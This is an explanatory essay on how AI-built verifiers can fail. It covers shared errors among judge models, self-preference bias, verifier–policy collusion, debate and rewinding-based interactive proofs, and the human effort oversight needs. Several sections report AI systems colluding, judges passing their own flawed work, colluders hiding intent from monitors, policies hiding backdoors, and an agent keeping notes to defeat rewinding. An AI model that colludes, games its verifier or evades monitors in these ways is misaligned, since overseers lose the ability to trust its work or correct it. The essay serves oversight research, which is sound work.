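A second verifier doesn't help with a fault that both verifiers miss. If both are models, or a model judges work by a similar model, a fault can get through in three ways. Suppose the policy writes a Fibonacci function that starts the series at 1, 1 when the task says 0, 1.

- *Shared error*: the judge makes the same mistake about where the series starts, so it finds nothing wrong.
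- *Self-preference*: the judge would catch the fault in an unrelated model's program, but passes it in its own or a close relative's.
- *Collusion*: the judge recognizes the fault and passes the program anyway, because its incentives or goals are aligned with the policy's.

Shared errors and collusion need different remedies, though people often confuse them. For example, rewarding a judge for finding faults may discourage collusion, but it doesn't help with a fault that the judge cannot recognize.

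### The cost of a shared blind spot

Suppose a developer has three judges that each miss 10% of faulty programs, and accepts a program only if none of them flags it. If the judges' misses are independent, only 0.1% of faulty programs (0.1³) get past all three.

Now suppose that half of each judge's misses are in a *shared blind spot*, a class of faults that all the judges miss. The share of faulty programs that get past every judge is then:

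**s + (1 − s)rⁿ**

Here s is the share of faults in the blind spot, r is each judge's miss rate on all other faults, and n is the number of judges. In this example s is 5% and r is about 5.3%. The table also gives the total cost if each judge costs $0.02 per program.

| Judges | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the blind spot | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $0.02 |
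| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | $0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | $0.06 |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 5.00% | $0.18 |

The second judge is worth having, but the rest add almost no benefit while increasing cost and false rejects. If each judge independently rejects 2% of correct programs, nine judges together reject 17%.

The 5% will also rise if training pushes the policy towards the blind spot, and no judge on the panel will lower the reward.

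*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, also splits errors into individual and shared ones, and assumes that AI progress removes individual errors faster. Suppose a new generation of judges misses only 4% of faults, but 90% of those misses are shared. Each judge is much better than before, but the shared misses still set a floor of 3.6%, down only from 5%, so a panel is hardly better than a single judge.

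### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models would otherwise look similar just from both being usually right.

When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. For the 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

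Having the same developer raised agreement between models by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, after accounting for accuracy and other features. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about capability with a different measure, called CAPA:

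**CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer, based on the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is the chance that two models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if their errors were independent. If two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four options, their expected agreement is about 81%. If their observed agreement is 90%, their CAPA is about 0.46, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

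Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

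Kim and colleagues showed why this happens by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given, which led it to overrate weaker models. It also underrated stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. A weak judge can therefore wrongly reject a stronger policy's answers as well as wrongly accept them, and training on these errors would discourage the policy from surpassing the judge.

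Differences between models can be useful in training. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the stronger model in each pair on labels from the weaker one. The stronger model improved more when the two made different mistakes.

### Newer models and larger panels

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models also share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails together, so a developer has to measure that directly.

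A few of the 17 problems might have faulty answer keys. The result also depended on the question format. No multiple-choice science question was missed by every model, perhaps because at least one of many models will guess correctly. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were 12.7% that every model got wrong. Most work that judges check is closer to the written version.

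These models were solving problems, not judging other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied judges directly. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

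Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

The nine-judge panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of the sentences they judged are ambiguous, so the models may have shared a defensible reading that most people did not choose. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

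Panels can still help when judges share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to label products for online shops. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. Most of the benefit came from a few models that made different mistakes, so a developer could get much of it with a smaller panel.

### Does a different developer help?

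In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table compares their results with those from *SynthAVE* on product labels and Chen on general questions. A correlation of 0 means that two models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the models always fail together.

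| Task | Correlation within a model family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| General questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder general questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| True or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In the worked example above, the correlation between any two judges is about 0.47. Assuming that half of all misses are shared is therefore realistic for related models and somewhat pessimistic for unrelated ones.

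A lower correlation does not guarantee many fewer shared misses. Gorbett and colleagues use this formula:

**missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If one judge misses 10% of faults and the other misses 5%, both miss the same fault 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent. At worst this rises to 5%, when the weaker judge misses every fault that the better one misses.

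If each judge misses 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. The benefit in the experiment was smaller. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families accepted 8.9%. With another method, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did not help. Joint error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, mostly for reasons other than family, including the models' accuracy.

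A checker from another model family can still catch some confident mistakes, as in the earlier experiments with Qwen and OLMo. But choosing a more accurate checker will often help more than choosing one from a different developer.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) presents a model of a network of reviewers in which truth eventually dominates if every false claim has even a small chance of being caught by a peer. A blind spot shared by all the reviewers breaks this condition, because the false claims it hides have no chance of being caught, however many reviewers there are.

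### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues propose an easy way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both judges two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share at least one error.

Suppose two judges review 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both also accept the true claim, which proves without an answer key that the judges share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, both accept only the false claim, which looks the same as a correct verdict.

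The test therefore gives a minimum, and it becomes less informative as judges become more consistent. A judge that never contradicts itself would pass every time, even if it had a large blind spot. A developer could ask judges both whether a program is correct and whether it contains a bug, but consistent answers would not show that the judges were right.

### When a judge favors its own work

Self-preference differs from a shared error because it depends on who wrote the work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it with programming tests, which have definite answers. Twelve models wrote programs, then judged whether each program would pass particular tests. For each judge, the researchers calculated:

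**self-preference ratio = false-accept rate on its own work / false-accept rate on unrelated models' work**

A ratio of 1 means no bias. It was about 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. A few models, including Qwen3-235B, showed no clear bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but that figure doesn't reveal its bias, which would matter a great deal if it judged a policy trained from GPT-5.

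The ratio may also include shared errors. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program, it would probably misunderstand the problem again as the judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tries to separate bias from real differences by comparing answers of equal quality. Having judges score several aspects of an answer separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

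Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favoring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced this bias, though the researchers had expected an increase. Judges may be responding to familiar style or reasoning rather than to a name. Pombal and colleagues found that using a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

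The bias also does not seem to disappear as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could worsen it.

Self-preference would harm training. A policy could score higher by imitating the judge than by doing better work, and the judge would give low scores to good work that looked unfamiliar. An unrelated judge should reduce self-preference and may cost no more, but it would not correct a bias that most models share.

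### Drexler's case against collusion

Collusion would be harder to fix than shared errors, because a judge could detect a fault and still not report it. If more capable judges were also more likely to collude, spending more on a stronger judge could make checking worse.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can avoid this by designing the whole system well, even if they do not trust any single model in it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument with later comments. It has six premises:

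1. **There are many differing systems.** Systems with different abilities, training and objectives find it harder to agree on a deception than two copies of the same model would.
2. **One honest critic is enough.** If any critic can expose the deception, collusion works only if every critic joins in.
3. **The systems have separate roles and opposed rewards.** Some propose answers, while others earn rewards for exposing faults in them.
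4. **Communication is limited.** Each system receives information only through a few channels that its designers have chosen.
5. **There is no shared memory.** A fixed model that handles each question separately cannot return a favor later.
6. **Knowledge of the situation is limited.** A system that does not know who else is involved, or what they know, cannot count on their cooperation.

Drexler concludes that people can set up conditions in which collusion is a losing strategy even for a selfish and extremely capable system. These conditions are practical because developers already have reasons to use varied critics, limited communication and fixed models.

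The first two premises matter most in combination. Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of colluding. If 20 critics act independently, the chance that all of them collude is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies of one model and all act the same way, it is still 90%. The same arithmetic applies to a shared blind spot.

Developers may therefore struggle to satisfy the first premise. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* objects that current AI looks more like many identical copies of one model than like Drexler's collection of different systems. Models from different developers also share many errors, although this does not show that they would share goals.

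The third premise requires a way to check the critics' reports, because otherwise a critic could earn rewards by inventing faults. Checking them may be manageable, since confirming a reported bug is usually easier than finding it.

The fifth premise fits a verifier better than it fits a policy in training. The verifier can stay fixed, but each training step changes the policy in response to earlier verdicts. The policy can therefore learn what the verifier lets through, even if the verifier has no goals and never cooperates with it.

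### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, rejected the argument in an online discussion with Drexler. He thinks it is hubris to expect a human design to stop 20 systems from cooperating if they are much smarter than people and would all do better by cooperating.

On this view, the systems could collude whenever each has something to gain from a deal, which is possible unless their goals are almost exactly opposed. They might even do so without communicating, if each can predict how the others reason and cooperates with those likely to cooperate in return. People would be left out because they could not predict the systems as well as the systems predict one another.

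Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires explicit assumptions and something like a theorem, not a general appeal to how smart the systems would be. He also objects to treating every highly capable system as a mind with its own plans. A model can answer questions extremely well without having goals that involve the other models.

Another participant suggested giving some systems the goal of exposing the others. Yudkowsky accepted that exactly opposite goals might give one system a reason to defect, but thought current training methods could not instill goals that precisely. Rewarding a critic for finding faults does not guarantee that finding faults becomes its goal. Yudkowsky also accepted that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubted that those systems could do enough to protect people from stronger ones built soon afterwards.

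The dispute is therefore about whether very capable verifiers would have lasting goals beyond the task, and whether they could predict each other well enough to act on those goals. Experiments on current models can't settle this, because Yudkowsky's claim is about much more capable ones.

A third participant took a middle position, arguing that large, carefully designed ensembles might resist collusion, but that two systems in an unconstrained game would become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable. A policy and a single judge are in that kind of game unless the developer restricts what they can do. If this view is right, safe checking needs many judges, each of which adds to the running cost. The relative cost could still stay flat, at a higher level, if stronger policies did not need ever larger ensembles.

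The same participant favors using AI where a bad suggestion can slow the work down but cannot make the result wrong. Searching for a formal proof is one example, because the proof checker rejects invalid steps whatever the model's goals are.

### Evidence of collusion in current systems

Researchers have measured shared errors and self-preference in many models, but there is much less evidence of collusion. In many experiments, researchers instruct the models to collude, which shows that the models can collude but not that they would do so on their own. The earlier concern that a model would write easy tests for its own code was also based on an argument about incentives, and the experiments did not measure whether models do this.

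*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of AI agents, distinguishes instructed collusion from *unprompted collusion*. In both, some agents give weight to a side objective as well as the group's task, but in unprompted collusion nobody has told them to.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites earlier studies that found unprompted collusion among trading agents and among agents that review each other's work. The second case is the closest to a verifier colluding with a policy. The reviewing agents openly discussed what they were doing, so a simple classifier based on their words could detect most of the collusion.

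Secret collusion would be harder to catch. Mohsin and Rahman ran simulated committees in which some agents had private instructions to push for the worse option. In 57% of the attempts, none of those agents argued for that option in public before the vote, so a monitor that read only the public discussion had little evidence of the collusion.

Other monitors read the agents' internal activations and had scored nearly perfectly in earlier tests. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions as the colluders but refused to follow them. A published detector could not tell the two groups apart, which suggests that it had mostly detected the instructions. A detector trained on agents' own choices did better, but its best version caught only 45% of attempts when set to allow false alarms in 1% of honest cases. The agents were open models with at most 32 billion parameters,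 and none had been trained to evade the detector.

According to the independent evaluator METR, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation coordinated without authorization in July 2026. This does not show that a verifier would knowingly pass a policy's bad work.

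## Interactive proofs that let a weak verifier check a strong model

A judge that shares the policy's errors, or colludes with it, can pass bad work without anyone noticing. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the *prover*, the party making the claim, random questions that are likely to expose a false claim, however capable the prover is. The method does not depend on the verifier's insight into the work.

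Suppose a color-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The color-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colors differ, the friend can always tell. If the colors are the same, the friend can only guess and is right half the time, so a false claim survives 20 rounds about one time in a million. A cleverer friend would do no better, because swapping balls of the same color changes nothing the friend can see.

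An interactive proof needs two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, which limits false rejects. *Soundness* means that any prover has at most a small, known probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim, which limits false accepts. This bound holds even for a prover trained against the verifier. Proof checkers offer a similar guarantee, but they must process the whole proof. The verifier in an interactive proof can do far less work than the computation it checks.

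The classical results apply to computations with an exact mathematical definition, which human judgement lacks. Researchers therefore model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. Each query takes someone's time, so the verifier should make as few as possible.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why no method can do this for every task. Suppose the task is to say whether the number of "yes" answers among a million human judgements is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so the verifier would have to check all of them. The two ways around this are to add a second prover that points out the first one's errors or to restrict the kind of task.

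### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the first approach in *AI safety via debate*. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. In one example, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument the debaters chose, not every argument about both places.

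A counting problem shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left. This takes 40 rounds, and doubling the range would add only one more. The judge only has to test whether the last number is prime.

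Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. In a small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Their proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this assumption, so that an honest debater needs little more computing than the task itself takes. The protocol has three steps:

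1. Alice does the task and writes out every step.
2. Bob points to a step that is wrong, if there is one.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking a person if it requires judgement.

The number of human judgements does not grow with the size of the task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate for a computation made of s simple logic gates. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits, with 30 to find the gate Bob pointed to and 3 for its two inputs and its output. For a trillion gates, it is about 43.

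The number of human ratings can be large even if it does not grow. Because people disagree, the 2023 paper also has a version in which Alice states how likely a person is to answer yes. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, Alice might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks many people and compares their answers with Alice's figure. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how strongly changes in people's answers affect the final result. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. The researchers probably chose those constants to keep the proof simple, and far fewer ratings might be enough in practice.

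### Why debate needs a truthful debater

If Bob does not report Alice's mistake, the verifier never checks it. Debate therefore fails if the two models miss the same mistake or collude. In the 2023 protocol, the honest debater can be much weaker than the dishonest one, but it must be able to do the task and must try to win by telling the truth. The reliance on one honest debater resembles Drexler's premise that one honest critic is enough.

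Opposed rewards give Bob a reason to object, but he can do so only if he finds the mistake. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. Later tests with human debaters found a serious exception, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. According to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the researchers' own account, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

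*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with prime numbers. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice splits the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false. Bob knows that Alice is lying, but he loses the debate because he can't identify a false claim without factoring the number, which could be infeasible for any computer.

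The 2023 protocol avoids this by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, so any mistake is visible. But that argument may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in a form that an AI can judge but infeasibly long in a form that people can judge. Breaking the short version into parts during the debate brings the original problem back.

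*Prover-estimator debate* offers a partial solution. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true and does not have to find the false one. Suppose Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so Bob's estimate will usually be off by only 10 percentage points, and by less if she splits the range again. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains little by lying.

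But Bob can use the same tactic against some honest arguments. If a correct argument has ten steps and depends on all of them, Bob can again say that exactly one step is false without knowing which. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the dishonest one, so it rejects both. It accepts only *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. One example is the argument that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do.

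The amount of computation the proof allows Bob also grows eightfold with each extra claim per split. With ten claims, this factor alone is about a billion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of stability.

### Replacing the second debater with rewinding

Chen and colleagues took the second approach by restricting the task so that a single untrusted prover is enough. They require the task to be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. A prover claiming a false result then has to falsify many answers, so the verifier can find a false one by checking a random sample.

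This works only if the prover must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. In the most efficient protocol that Chen and colleagues give for robust tasks, the prover first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of all its answers. A prover that could break the cryptography could change its answers later. This is a problem for a method of checking arbitrarily strong policies. In the versions without cryptography, the verifier's work grows with the size of the task.

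*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which is possible only because the prover is a computer program. The verifier controls the machine that runs the model, so it can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit together. This has the same effect as making the model write down all its answers in advance.

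The task takes the form of a *circuit*, a fixed diagram of simple logic gates and *oracle gates*, each of which puts one yes-or-no question to the oracle. The protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier reads the circuit once and stores a summary that it can reuse for every input.
2. The prover runs the circuit and records the value at every gate, including the oracle's answers. It encodes this record so that even a small change to the record alters a large part of the code.
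3. The verifier asks for a few symbols of the code, rewinding the prover before each request. This tests whether the gates lead to the claimed result if the recorded oracle answers are right.
4. The verifier picks oracle gates at random, recovers the recorded question and answer for each, and puts the question to the real oracle.
5. The verifier accepts the result only if every check passes.

Suppose the task can tolerate changes to a share ε of the oracle's answers. If the claimed result is wrong but the record is otherwise consistent, more than ε of the recorded answers must be false. Each random check then finds a false answer with a probability above ε, so k independent checks miss them all with a probability below:

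**(1 − ε)ᵏ**

With ε = 1%, 459 checks reduce this to 1%.

| ε | Checks for a 1% chance of missing the fault | Checks for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 13,809 |

The formula does not include the size of the task, so the guarantee is the same for a task with 10,000 judgements, where the 459 checks cover 4.6% of them, and a task with a billion, where they cover less than a millionth.

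The full theorem also covers the rest of the protocol. For a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates, and leaving out constants and factors that grow very slowly with size, Guan and colleagues prove that:

- the verifier makes about 1/ε oracle queries and takes time proportional to n + m + 1/ε;
- the one-time reading of the circuit takes time proportional to n + m + S;
- an honest prover always succeeds, in time proportional to n + m + S when ε is not too small;
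- a cheating prover succeeds with a probability of at most 1/3, however much computing power it has.

Each repetition with a fresh copy of the prover divides the last figure by three, so five runs reduce it to less than half a percent. This is the strongest result for keeping the amount of checking flat on tasks that involve human judgement. As long as the theorem's assumptions hold, the verifier needs no more queries and accepts no more false claims, however capable the policy becomes. Debate needs fewer queries, but only with a truthful debater.

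Avoiding cryptography matters more as AI improves. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. They point out that AI has recently produced candidate refutations of one well-known assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though these are still under review.

### What the experiment measured

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a weak digit classifier like the one in the original debate experiment. Each oracle query showed the classifier six random pixels of an image and asked whether it predicted a particular digit. The circuit combined up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) of these answers and returned the majority answer. They used 50 images and set the chance of a false accept at about one in a trillion. The table gives the median results, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the circuit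 directly.

| Oracle gates | Verifier's queries | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 1 million | 76 | 3.97× | 64.8× |
| 4 million | 76 | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 17 million | 78 | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The number of queries hardly changed while the circuit grew by a factor of 260,000. About 76 queries were enough because the majorities were clear, with a median ε of at least 30%. The verifier was faster than running the circuit directly only when the circuit had more than about seven million oracle gates.

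The last column looks worse for checking, which includes the work of producing a proof. In the larger circuits, the ratio of checking work to the work of producing an answer stayed flat, but at nearly 60 to 1. This comparison is harsh because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query only looked one up. If every answer came from a large model, the extra arithmetic would be a much smaller share of the total.

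The main saving is in human judgements. At $0.10 each, answering all 67 million questions would cost $6.7 million, while answering 80 would cost $8. But if no human judgements are needed, a developer who owns the hardware can often rerun the computation for less than a proof would cost.

The experiment does not show that this task needs the protocol. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a verifier could estimate a majority without a prover by asking roughly the same number of random questions itself. The protocol becomes useful when the circuit processes the answers further, or when later questions depend on earlier answers. The researchers also chose images with a clear majority and assumed that saving and restoring the model takes no work, although each restore of a real model copies its state.

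A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, an efficient cryptographic proof system, on an ordinary computation without an oracle. The rewinding prover was about twice as fast as Flock's, partly because it did not need the cryptographic fingerprints.

### Which training tasks qualify?

The first condition is that someone can write the task as a circuit. Most training tasks, such as fixing a software bug, do not come with a procedure for finding the answer, but the circuit can describe how to check an answer. The policy might propose a bug fix, and the circuit might describe a review that asks people a million questions about the fix and combines their answers. The policy then proves what the review would have concluded, so nobody has to carry it out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same idea in their 2023 debate protocol.

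The proof can be no better than the review. If the review leaves out an important question, or if people consistently misjudge some kind of answer, the policy can exploit this without making a false claim. Writing the circuit therefore raises the same problem as writing a formal specification.

Requiring robustness excludes many more tasks. Suppose the review asks whether each of a million lines of code is harmless and accepts the program only if every answer is yes. A policy that has hidden one backdoor has to falsify only one answer, and checking 459 answers at random would find it about once in 2,200 attempts. John Wentworth raises the same objection in another form when he argues that an adversary needs only one fault that the reviewer overlooks.

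The researchers' own examples of tasks that need better oversight have the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues describe a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, because one bad clause can ruin the contract. Guan and colleagues describe a model that searches hundreds of pages of company records for violations of the law, where a single email can prove a violation.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with the backdoor. If five people review each of the million lines, the policy has to falsify three of five million answers to hide the bad line, which is a smaller share than the one in a million needed without redundancy. Redundancy would have to spread the effect of each fault across many different questions, and the researchers leave open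 how to do this in general.

The best-suited tasks combine many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, such as estimating how often a chatbot gives bad advice across a million conversations, or deciding whether most of a large body of research supports a treatment. Even for these tasks, robustness depends on the case. If 80% of the judgements favor one side, the policy has to falsify many of them to reverse the result, but if only 50.1% do, it needs to falsify very few. With 459 checks, a verifier that assumed ε was 1% when it was really 0.01% would catch a minimal lie only 4.5% of the time.

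A policy that chooses its own outcomes could learn to produce such close calls. A developer could protect against this by requiring a margin, for example accepting work only if the record shows 55% approval. To pass work with less than 50% approval, the policy would then have to falsify at least 5% of the answers. But the verifier would also reject good work with 50% to 55% approval.

The theorem also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and that an honest prover knows that answer. In training, the policy would have to predict what people would say. An honest policy that predicted correctly 99% of the time would pass all 459 checks only about 1% of the time, because a single mismatch leads to rejection. The verifier could allow some mismatches, but only if a false result required clearly more wrong answers than an honest policy gives. For example, if a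 false result required 5% wrong answers, a cheating policy would average about 23 mismatches in 459 checks and the honest policy about 5.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies the similar problem of a human verifier who makes mistakes. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Splitting a review into small checks can still help if each one becomes easy enough for people to get right.

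Finally, the prover must have no memory outside the state the verifier restores. This is realistic for a model that only reads and writes text, as long as the saved state includes everything it has read and the source of its random choices. It is much harder to guarantee for an agent with access to the internet, shared files or other models. If the agent can leave itself a note before each rewind, it can keep its false answers consistent, and the soundness guarantee no longer holds. A developer could let the agent do the task with all its tools and then question a copy on a sealed machine, but would also have to move every record the proof depends on to that machine.

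Chen and colleagues list as open questions which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether any similar protocol could work when the verifier has no description of the computation. The second question covers the tasks where developers would most want such a proof, which are those only the newest policy can do and nobody yet knows how to review.

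## The human work that remains

An interactive proof needs someone to write the circuit and someone to answer the verifier's questions. The other AI-built verifiers depend on people too, who do four things:

- They state what they want, in a task description or a formal specification.
- They supply reference solutions, or confirm that a solution a model found is right.
- They audit the verifier by checking some of its verdicts themselves.
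- They decide whether to trust the verifier, and for which work.

In the formula for relative checking cost, the first two mostly add to F and the audits add to h. The decision to trust may take little time, but someone has to be accountable for it.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) describes a system designed to limit human work. An AI lists every assumption that a person's request left out, and the person approves or rejects each one. The AI then reasons from the approved assumptions in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. The person's work grows with the number of assumptions, not the length of the argument.

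A stronger model cannot take over all of this work, because some of the information exists only in the user's head. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu et al., 2026) examined 203 bugs in programs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 191 in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash. More than 80% were visible in a plain-language description of what the program did. Of those, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something unspecified. For example, a program might return a fallback value where the user wanted an error message. A better model may guess more accurately what the user wanted, but only the user can confirm it.

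### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that human checking will limit how much of AI's output is useful. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and give each task i two costs:

**cost to automate = i / K**

**cost to verify = w × t / S**

K combines computing power and reusable knowledge, w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes to learn the true outcome, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. Firms automate a task if the cost of automating it is below the wage. They can afford to check it if the cost of checking is below a budget, B.

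The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that firms can afford to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose the wage is 1 and people can afford to check half of all tasks. If K is 0.4, firms automate 40% of tasks and the gap is −10 percentage points. If K doubles to 0.8, the gap is 30 points. Once K reaches 1, firms automate every task and the gap is 50 points. After that, it grows only if people become worse at checking.

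Catalini and colleagues expect that to happen. Experience comes from routine work or simulated practice, and it fades over time. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nothing replaces it, S eventually falls by half and the cost to verify doubles. The paper's evidence is a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This shows that fewer people are starting out, but not that they will become worse checkers.

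Hiring people with more experience may not help either, because wages can rise faster with experience than checking speed does. Suppose speed is proportional to experience, while wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then checks four times as fast but costs eight times as much per hour, so each check costs twice as much.

Dividing the cost to verify by the cost to automate gives something close to the human part of the relative checking cost:

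**w × t × K / (S × i)**

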